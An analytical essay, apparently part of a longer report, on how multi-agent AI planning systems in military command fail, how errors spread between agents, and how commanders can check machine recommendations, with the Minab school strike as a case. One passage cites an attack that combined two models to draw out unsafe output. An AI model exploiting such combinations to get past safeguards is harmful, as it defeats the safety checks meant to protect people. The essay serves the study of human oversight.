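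| Agent | Plan for 6 March | Where it assumes the battery will be | Basis for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Trucks deliver rockets to Milford at 04:00 | Milford | Status report of 3 March |
| Strike | The battery fires from Ashby at 05:00 | Ashby | Its own range calculation |
| Collection | A drone circles above Ashby from 04:30, watching the guns and looking for civilians | Colne | Draft plan of 1 March |

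Each plan is valid on its own. The road to Milford is open, Ashby is within range of the guns, and the air above Ashby is clear if the battery is at Colne. But when the plans are carried out together, the trucks arrive at an empty field at Milford, and the battery waits at Ashby with nothing to fire. If it had rockets, it would fire them through the drone's orbit.

The fault exists only in the combination of the three plans, so examining any one more closely would not reveal it, and changing any one would not fix it. If the trucks go to Ashby, the drone is still in the way. If the drone moves, the launchers are still empty. If the battery stays at Milford or goes to Colne, it is out of range. The orchestrator could have prevented this by giving the three agents the same position to plan from.

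The commander may see only the orchestrator's summary: rockets delivered at 04:00, drone on station at 04:30, battery fires at 05:00. The times are consistent, but the summary leaves out the place names. If the commander asks why the battery is going to Ashby, the system can truthfully answer that Milford is out of range, which doesn't help. In a conventional headquarters, a supply officer would have had to ask someone where to send the trucks. Richard and colleagues point out that when an orchestrator takes over this coordination, the checking that came with it disappears.

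### How a combination fails when its parts work

Richard and colleagues call this kind of fault joint inconsistency, meaning that outputs which are valid individually contradict one another once combined. Sometimes the contradiction appears only when three plans are combined. If a brigade has ten trucks and each of three plans needs four, it has enough trucks for any two plans but not for all three. Someone who compared the plans in pairs would find nothing wrong.

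Agents can also produce behaviour together that none of them produces alone. Suppose one agent sends drones to whichever of two roads has the older photographs, and another sends supply convoys down whichever road has drones overhead, because that road is safer. The drones photograph the east road and a convoy turns onto it. Now the west road has the older photographs, so the drones leave and the convoy turns round. The convoy could shuttle between the roads all day, although neither agent has a rule telling it to cause this and each can justify every order it gave. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by using two models together, when each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attack, not a planning system, but it shows that testing two components separately can miss what they do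 together. Such behaviour can also be useful, and one reason for building these systems is the hope that a group will solve problems its members can't.

An error can seem better supported as agents relay it. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 50% chance that the enemy will cross at a certain ford. A drone then photographs bridging vehicles there, which are four times as likely to be present if the enemy plans to cross as if it doesn't. The odds of a crossing rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. The collection agent reports the likely crossing, and the supply and strike agents repeat it in their own reports. If an orchestrator treats the three reports as independent evidence, it will multiply the original odds by four three times and reach 64:1, or 98%, even though all three reports rest on the same photograph.

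Inherited errors can make coding agents much less effective. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a benchmark in which agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same program. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each attempt started from a correct version of the program, but 36.5% when it started from what earlier attempts had left behind. A hand-off can also stop an error. In another experiment the paper cites, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false statement when it was labelled as coming from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words were presented as their own thought. That experiment used single claims in maths and logic problems, so its results may not carry over to intelligence reports, which are harder to check.

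How the agents are connected affects where an error spreads. In a chain, a mistake by the first agent can reach every later one. An orchestrator in the middle can catch a mistake by the supply agent before it reaches the others, but the orchestrator's own mistakes reach every agent at once. Letting all the agents read one another's work creates more chances to catch errors but also more routes for spreading them. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that the framework connecting the agents affects performance about as much as the choice of model. They also cite a count in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so it is hard to say which arrangement is best.

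### The arithmetic of links and chains

Each of n agents can exchange messages with n − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so

pairwise links = n(n − 1)/2

Three agents have 3 links between them, ten have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. An officer who spent one minute on each of the 4,950 links would need more than 82 hours. Conflicts like the one over the trucks appear only when three plans are considered together, so looking for them would mean examining 161,700 groups of three. A system in which one orchestrator talks to 99 other agents has only 99 links, but then every reason that reaches the commander has passed through the orchestrator's summary.

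Long chains have a different problem. If a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, nobody corrects mistakes, and errors are independent, then

chance that every step succeeds = pⁿ

Twenty steps that are each 98% reliable all succeed 0.98²⁰ = 67% of the time. For a hundred such steps, the figure is 13%.

Errors in a real system are seldom independent. If all twenty steps depend on the same map, and the only error is that the map is wrong in 2% of operations, then the steps all fail together and the whole chain succeeds 98% of the time. If instead no two errors ever occur in the same operation, the chain fails in 20 × 2% = 40% of operations and succeeds in 60%. The chain's success rate can therefore be anywhere from 60% to 98%, even though each step is still 98% reliable.

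Cross-checking can also raise the chain's success rate. If a checker catches three quarters of the errors at each step and someone fixes them, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the chain succeeds 90% of the time. But if half of the errors come from misreadings that the checker also makes, it catches only three quarters of the other half, and the chain succeeds 78% of the time. So shared errors can make an unchecked chain look better while making checks less effective. This is a concern for any force that builds all its agents, including the checkers, on one or two models.

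### What an officer inherits at a change of watch

A long-running system keeps a memory so that it does not have to start afresh every few hours. Suppose that at 01:00 a drone photographs six covered lorries in the village of Redmire. An agent concludes that they belong to an enemy supply company and stores that conclusion. At 03:00 the radio traffic near Redmire stops. Because the supply company is already in its memory, the agent interprets the silence as preparation for an attack and stores that too. The officer who takes over the watch at 06:00 reads that there is a supply company at Redmire and that an attack is likely within a day, although the only observations were six covered lorries and a radio silence.

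Richard and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a hypothetical system that maintains a shared picture of the sea for a naval task group. When the watch changes, the system passes on its earlier inferences along with its observations, without marking which are which. The incoming officer gets a coherent picture at once but cannot tell how much of it comes from observation. The outgoing officer may at least remember how little evidence there was. Wiping the system's memory at every handover would solve this, but it would also remove the continuity the system is meant to provide.

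A stored inference also affects what the system observes next. If the agent has decided that Redmire matters, it may send more drones there and collect more reports about Redmire while nobody watches the next valley. Correcting the record is also awkward. If someone finds at 07:00 that the lorries belong to a dairy, deleting the 01:00 entry does not remove the attack forecast, because the agent stored it separately. Researchers have proposed linking each conclusion to the evidence behind it, so that a correction can follow the links. Other agents may still keep acting on the old version until the correction reaches every copy, a delay that Richard and colleagues regard as a serious limitation in command and control.

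### Experiments on why these systems fail

In the best-known study of failures in multi-agent systems built on language models, Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), coordination breakdowns and design faults did as much harm as the errors of individual models. This suggests that better models alone would not have removed most of the problems, though today's models are much stronger than those in the 2025 study.

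A type of failure identified in a failed run did not necessarily cause the run to fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Cemri and colleagues often found inadequate checking in runs that succeeded. If the record of a failed run shows that nobody checked the result, a reader cannot tell from the record alone whether a check would have prevented the failure.

### Naming the agent and the step responsible

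Researchers have also tested whether a model can read the record of a failed run and find what caused the failure. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark of 184 such records in which experts had marked the agent and the step responsible. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Earlier methods for finding the step that caused a failure did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that on shorter records, a random guess finds the right step 19.1% of the time, while a model that read the whole record at once found it 15.9% of the time. On longer records, guessing scores 4.2% and the model scored 5.2%. The paper's own method works backwards from the visible failure to find which earlier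 steps contributed to it, then uses a model to identify which repair would have prevented the failure. It finds the right step 50% of the time on the shorter records and 33% on the longer ones.

Newer models do about as well without special methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on part of the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of the shorter records, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the longer ones. The percentages imply only about 28 longer records, so one more correct answer would have added nearly four points.

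An investigator needs to know what each agent read as well as what it wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset could not be reliably attributed, because the records omit the agents' inputs. They built the TraceElephant benchmark, which has complete records of 220 failures. Their best method for reading records found the step that caused the failure 30% of the time with the complete records, and 17% of the time without the inputs and the description of the system.

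According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers built an even larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, by inserting a single error into successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. This gave them 12,326 failures with known causes. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on all of these benchmarks, including the highest in the table for TraceElephant and Who&When Pro.

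| Benchmark | Highest score for naming the agent | Highest score for naming the step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, shorter records | 69% | 52% |
| Who&When, longer records | 82% | 39% |
| TraceElephant | 71% | 38% |
| Who&When Pro (planted errors) | 69% | 72% |

These scores come from different methods and partly from different samples, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. They do show large gains since 2025. The strongest closed models might well score higher on the last two benchmarks, on which Su and colleagues did not test them. A planted error may also be easier to find than a natural one, because everything before it was going well.

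A model can score low even when its internal activity contains information about where the mistake is. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the internal activity of small open models. For one of them, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the shorter records, while the model's own best answers were right 14% of the time. A stated explanation can therefore also fall short by leaving out information the model has.

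People disagree about these cases too. Before discussing the difficult cases, the experts who labelled TraceElephant scored 0.72 for agreement on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some failures have no single agent or step at fault. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual task is to identify one of each, and that it would need extending where several causes interact. In the failed strike, none of the three planners fits the definition, because no change to one plan would have saved the operation. Chen and colleagues hold a later agent responsible if its job was to catch a mistake and it missed it. This rule points to the orchestrator, which is probably where a commander would want the repair made.

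### Records, messages, shared assumptions and reruns

A provenance record lists where each piece of information came from, when, and which agents it passed through. It would show the orchestrator that three reports of a crossing rest on one photograph, and it could mark the supply company at Redmire as an inference. The system has to write the record when it stores the information, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. Richard and colleagues suspect that few deployed systems do this. Like Lumbra's tracing of claims to their sources, even a complete record cannot show which of the reports an agent read influenced its decision. Longo warns that rules requiring traceability may demonstrate control on paper without supporting anyone's judgement.

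Structured messages address the loss of place names in the summary. If every plan had a required field for the battery's position at 05:00, a simple program could detect that Milford, Ashby and Colne are different places. Richard and colleagues also describe proposals for separate checking agents that inspect each message before it is passed on. Such checks catch entries that are missing, badly formed or out of range, but not well-formed entries that are wrong, such as a grid reference for the wrong ridge.

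A shared list of assumptions goes a step further. All the agents would take the battery's position from the list, and any agent that needed a different position would have to request a change. With 100 agents, this means 100 comparisons with the list instead of 4,950 between agents. However, the list can hold only the assumptions that somebody thought to write down. An error in it would also make every plan wrong in the same way, so the plans would still agree with each other.

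Of these remedies, only rerunning the system with one agent changed tests causes directly. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) did this with 62 failures by single agents in a simulated retailer's back office. For each failure, a diagnosing model chose one step and a replacement action. The researchers restored the simulation to that step, made the change and let the original agent continue. The best of 13 diagnosing models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points compared with reruns in which the agent repeated its original action. No model found a fix for five of the failures.

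The subtraction matters because a second attempt may succeed by luck. *MASIF* (2026) reran failed multi-agent tasks. In one set-up, repeating the original step without correction rescued 42.1% of the failures, and correcting the step brought no clear further benefit. The correction did help substantially in four of the seven set-ups. Without the uncorrected reruns, an investigator would have credited the correction with successes it did not cause.

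A rerun also has to start from the same state as the original, which is hard to ensure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulation at 24 points and restored it from copies that appeared identical. The simulation's tools failed at random. With a 5% failure rate, the restored version diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases, and with a 20% rate, it diverged in 20. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved state had omitted the simulation's position in its random number sequence, and saving that too removed every difference. A military system that draws on live sensors and outside databases has much more state to save.

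Changing one agent at a time would not have explained the failed strike either, because two of the plans had to change together. Three agents give seven combinations to test: each agent alone, three pairs, and all three together. Running each combination 20 times, plus 20 runs with nothing changed, takes 160 runs. Ten agents give 1,023 combinations. Such testing is feasible after an exercise if investigators can first narrow down which agents to test, but not for a commander waiting for dawn on 6 March.

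### Human staffs are opaque too

A defender of these systems can fairly object that commanders have never been able to trace all the reasons behind a staff's plan. A general can't observe a logistics officer's reasoning, and people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable. Reports lose their caveats as they move up the chain of command, and a tired officer handing over a watch will also mix what he saw with what he concluded. A headquarters of 100 people has 4,950 pairs, just as a system of 100 agents does. Two human staffs given the same problem would probably produce different plans, and few people would call that a malfunction.

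The comparison is sound as far as it goes, and it rules out one argument against the machines. Nobody can reasonably require a commander to be able to reconstruct every step of a plan, because no commander has ever been able to do that.

The comparison with a human staff is weaker on how faults are discovered. A supply officer who calls to ask where the battery will be may discover a fault by accident, whereas an agent that already has a position in its status report has no reason to check. Officers also tend to make different mistakes because they have had different careers, while a hundred agents built on one model may all misread an order in the same way. Staff colleges can produce uniform thinking too, so this is a difference of degree. A general's knowledge of which officers are rash also has no close equivalent for agents whose memory and tools keep changing.

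Agents also hand off work faster than a human staff does. In a night, staff members might pass each other a few dozen important judgements, slowly enough for someone to grow uneasy about one of them. Agents can make thousands of hand-offs in that time.

Agents could be easier to trace than people in one way. A system can keep everything that each agent read and wrote, and investigators can run it again with one input changed, which they can't do with a human staff. But this is possible only if the designers record the inputs and save the system's complete state, and it mostly helps after the event. The attribution benchmarks also cover only software, so there is no human score to compare with the 38% or 52% for finding the right step. Researchers could make a comparison by giving a human staff and a system of agents the same operation to plan, planting the same false report in both, and measuring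 how long investigators take to find it.

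## Checking machine recommendations under time pressure

An officer who has to approve a plan during an operation may have only seconds to check the software's recommendation, while investigators can spend weeks tracing a fault through a system's records. The software has also usually been right many times before. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, an officer approves a strike on a decoy because the software recommended it. In an error of omission, an officer overlooks that the target photographs are six years old because the software gave no warning.

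### What people lose by only watching

People who stop doing a task and only watch a machine do it tend to lose track of what is happening. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites laboratory work by Wickens and Kessel in which operators who no longer controlled a system reacted more slowly and less accurately.

Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on automation in a meta-analysis in 2014. Each experiment compared systems that automated a task to different degrees. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage, or if it took over a later stage in the sequence from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside,

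τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Three systems make three pairs. If the more automated system scored higher in two of the pairs and lower in the third, τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. τ is 1 if the more automated system scored higher in every pair, and −1 if it scored lower in every pair.

| Outcome | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | −0.34 |
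| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped people while it worked but left them worse off when it failed. The losses were most likely when a system selected actions rather than only analysing information. Agent Network is in this riskier group because it is meant to recommend courses of action, whereas a map that marks probable enemy vehicles only analyses information.

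These averages measure how consistently the outcomes moved with automation, but not how large the losses were. Jamieson and Skraaning, whose experiments with nuclear operators had mixed results, also doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. The causes of the losses are also uncertain. A later experiment, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, did not replicate an earlier finding that people who trusted the automation more were slower to take over from it. With more automation, people who reported a higher workload took over less accurately, which fits poorly with the common view that operators fail because they have too little to do.

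### Advice on friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant saw ten aircraft, one at a time, and had ten or seven seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

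Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who had identified none.

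Some of the advice was right, so a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much advice influences people than of how often it misleads them.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, which a careful person could solve without help, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers considered only wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as skill at the task, the figures were 8.3% for cadets and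 18.2% for the public.

The cadets' better result may come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the study cannot establish the cause. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). This is sensible if the description is true, but it means a department's assurances about testing can affect how carefully its officers check a system.

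Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably far too high, because they seem to have included trials in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. The number of trials they analysed is about what we would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice. People who were already right and kept their answer would then be counted as rejecting the advice.

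Too much distrust of machine recommendations can kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

The experiment could not test errors of omission, because nobody had a chance to notice a problem that the adviser had missed. A survey that takes about 12 minutes also cannot reproduce months of working with software that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

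### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI tools with working military crews in a series of two-week events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers work alongside the crews and build tools to speed up their decisions. The first event, held in Las Vegas in April 2025, dealt with a function called "perceived actionable entity", according to Edwards (2025), in *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*. The term roughly means recognising that something on the battlefield calls for a response.

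In DASH 2, that summer, six companies and one military team built tools for choosing a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and the software was about as accurate as people.

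Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the machine's plans were not viable. He gave the example of software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He thought developers would fix such mistakes, and that two weeks had been too short to build in proper checks.

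By his figures, the machine was 120 times as fast as people and offered about three times as many plans. The Department of War says the machine produced 30 times as many options as the human teams. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, quotes the project's leader, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that the machines were 16 times as fast. These figures may come from different measurements, but the Air Force does not appear to have explained why they differ.

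DASH 3 took place that autumn with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. Each problem required a whole course of action, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance to support it. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the Air Force rated 97% of the best tool's plans as viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human crews' plans.

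| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon for a target | Plan a course of action |
| Time for the machine | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time for people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Quality of the machine's plans | "On par" with people's | 97% viable for the best tool |
| Quality of people's plans | No figure published | 48% viable |

Part of this large gap probably reflects a real advantage. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund explains that everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, and that people often forgot it under pressure but the best software did not. But he also gives reasons for caution. The organisers chose unfamiliar problems and deliberately put the crews under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience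 of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reworked the briefing's spreadsheets and text so that its software could use them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The Air Force has not said who judged the plans, what counted as viable, whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or how many plans and crews there were. It also compares the best machine with human crews in general, which overstates how well the machines typically did. If seven equally good tools each produced viable plans 80% of the time, and judges scored 20 plans from each, the highest score would average about 91% by luck alone. Such luck is unlikely to explain most of a 49-point gap, but an average for all the tools would better indicate what a commander should expect.

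The tools also faced little of the weather that had caused trouble in DASH 2. The simulation could not fully include it, so staff introduced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs. But choosing an infrared weapon on a cloudy day is a different kind of error, a failure to apply a constraint, and the 97% figure doesn't show that developers had fixed it.

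None of these results shows how many of the machines' bad plans the crews caught. Henley reports that trust in the tools rose steadily during DASH 3. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Someone who treats a plan as a draft will probably check it, but may stop checking once the drafts are usually good enough to send.

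In 2026, the Air Force began to combine the tools. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes an event that combined services from earlier sprints and applied them to problems across air, space, sea, land and cyberspace. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force observed faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines. Another sprint put a Space Force member in charge of a mixed crew and collected workload data, according to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. A government-owned orchestrator let competing companies' applications run in the same test environment. The Air Force does not appear to have published figures from either event that are comparable to the 97% and 48%. Such figures would be useful because,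 when tools are combined, one tool's error can become the next tool's input.

### Six thousand options an hour

When software writes plans faster than people can read them, checking becomes the slowest part of the work. If an officer spent 30 seconds on each option that one company's tool produced in an hour during DASH 2, the total would be

6,000 × 30 seconds = 180,000 seconds = 50 hours

Keeping up would take 50 officers working without a break. A single officer would have 0.6 seconds per option. Thirty seconds per check is optimistic, since the crews in General Claude's account took more than five minutes to produce each of their own plans. At five minutes per check, the checking would take 500 hours.

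The same calculation works for any system:

officers needed = recommendations per hour × seconds per check / 3,600

Maven reportedly produces 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Checking each one for 30 seconds would occupy nine officers. A cell of 20 people could spend 72 seconds on each recommendation, but only if they did nothing else.

Developers can reply that nobody needs to check 6,000 options. The software produced about 300 options for each of about 20 problems, and a commander needs only one per problem. Collins reports that the two companies' systems ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. An officer who checked the top three for each problem would review 60 options, taking half an hour at 30 seconds each or five hours at five minutes each.

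Ranking saves work, but it can put options at the top because the software has scored them too highly. If the software ignores cloud when it scores the options, it may overrate infrared weapons, and all three leading options may use one. The officer then compares three plans that share a flaw and never sees the radar-guided alternative in 40th place. A better shortlist would include the best option of each main type, even if some scored lower.

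An officer could also check a random sample. If a share e of the options is bad, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is about

(1 − e)ⁿ

If 10% of the options were bad, a sample of 60 would miss them all only 0.2% of the time, so sampling would quickly expose a generally unreliable tool. It is much worse at finding rare errors. If six of the 6,000 options would hit a school, a sample of 60 has only about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the officer would have to check roughly 2,400 options, which takes about 20 hours at 30 seconds each.

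A short program could automatically check every option and reject any plan that sends an infrared weapon through cloud, needs more fuel than the aircraft carries or hits a place on the no-strike list. Fatigue wouldn't affect these checks, and they would have caught the mistake that General Claude described. The Department of War says that, in one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. But the program applies only the rules that someone has written, to whatever data it has. If the weather report is six hours old or the no-strike list omits a school, a bad plan can pass the check.

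A sensible headquarters would combine all three methods. It would check everything against the constraints, examine a varied shortlist closely, and randomly sample both what the software recommended and what it rejected. This would make the checking workload manageable for choices among weapons. It would help less when the basic description of a target is wrong, because every option for striking that target would share the error.

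### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Checking can fail even when the crew has only one recommendation to consider. US Patriot missile batteries use automatic tracking and identification equipment to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen.

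Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in that equipment. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and worsened because units routinely defaulted to the automated settings. A crew member who follows such a setting because the unit always does may have no personal bias towards machines. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures for using current software require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions about how the organisation works. Training individual officers to be more sceptical would then achieve little unless the procedures changed too.

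### Maven and the school at Minab

The United States used Maven heavily in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to Just Security, US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. In May, Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said that coordinating targets across the region now took hours instead of weeks, so the claim about seconds evidently covers only part of the process.

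On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), in which officials involved in the inquiry describe an accumulation of smaller failures.

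The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and US intelligence still classified the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and entrances separated the school from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. One analyst reportedly noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The site then went into Maven with its old classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

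Officials told the newspaper that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. They also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this. If they took the lack of a warning to mean the intelligence was sound, they made the error of omission that the West Point experiment could not test.

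Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it reportedly added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. An anonymous source says they have already caught some anomalies. The earlier software could have worked as designed and still lacked a check that its users assumed it had, so the addition doesn't prove that it malfunctioned.

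Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model, Claude, at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, the model had played in the strike.

CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who wrote in March that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final call at Minab. The Pentagon says that the incident is still under investigation. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission has already concluded that there are reasonable grounds to regard the American attack as indiscriminate,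 and so as a war crime. The mission also found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

The software's role is still partly unknown. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school site, but the officials' account in the Los Angeles Times leaves open how much of the recommendation came from the software rather than its users. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing reported so far shows the software choosing by itself to strike the school. Nobody has shown publicly that a language model handled this target. Just Security mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, which would be a different failure from taking the absence of a warning to mean safety, though both could have happened at different points in the process.

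Global Security Review argues that flawed intelligence was a more likely cause than AI, and that people validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. The first point is strong because the classification had been wrong for most of a decade, and a slow process run entirely by people could have used it too. The second is hard to reconcile with the visible soccer pitch, unless the reviewers used old images or looked only briefly. Even if the software made no error, the speed it made possible could have left less time to notice the mistake.

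Spending half an hour comparing each of the first 1,000 targets with recent imagery would have taken 500 hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm could have done this in just over six eight-hour days when it had ten members. Cuts had reduced the team to one person, who would have needed more than 62 days. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because planners chose not to involve the team, according to officials. The Los Angeles Times reports that it is unclear whether such a review would have raised doubts about the site. Even so, the shortage of checkers and the decision not to use them seem to have mattered at least as much as the speed of the software.

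### When approval becomes routine

A human signature on every strike does not show whether a person or the AI made the decision. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula says in Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. A headquarters can move from the first to the second without changing its rules.

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. One officer approves them all. Another rejects 50 for reasons unrelated to the errors, which removes, on average, one wrong target and 49 right ones. A third examines the evidence and finds 15 of the wrong ones. All three have the same authority to decide, but the first officer approves the software's list unchanged, so the software determines which targets the force strikes.

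An officer who starts out checking recommendations thoroughly can end up approving them with little checking, without ever choosing to. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, someone who thoroughly checks 50 has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finding no errors. The officer reasonably concludes that the checks take too long and shortens them. Headquarters sees that approvals now take a minute each, plans the next day's strikes on that basis and gives some of the checkers other work. After that, an officer who wants ten minutes to check one target delays everyone else and has to explain why, whereas approving it requires no explanation. More accurate software speeds up this process because checkers find errors even less often.

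Dividing the work among several people can hide the change. An analyst may assume that the software flags old data, a lawyer may assume that the analyst has looked at recent images, and a commander may assume that the analyst and lawyer have both done their jobs. At Minab, the crucial judgement was that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard. If nobody reconsidered it in February, whoever classified the site years earlier effectively made the decision, and the judgement may have been correct at that time. Routine approval can therefore let an old database entry determine a decision, as well as an algorithm.

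Commanders have long signed plans they had no time to verify, and this can be responsible. A general who approves a target list after analysts, lawyers and planners have examined it can rely on their checks without repeating them. But when software reduces hours of staff work to minutes, some of those checks may be lost, and no one could tell this from the general's signature.

In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A headquarters could look for signs of this problem in its own records, such as how long each approval took and how many recommendations officers rejected. But if officers approved every one of 1,000 recommendations, the records may not show whether the software was right each time or the officers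 weren't checking. To find out, someone has to know which recommendations are wrong before the officers review them.

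## Testing whether a commander can supervise the system

An exercise can test supervisability, meaning whether a human operator can serve as an effective check on a system's behaviour. The people running the exercise can plant errors in the system's recommendations, so they know which ones are wrong before any officer reviews them. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testers have concentrated on the machine's performance and reliability, not on how it fits together with the people who operate it.

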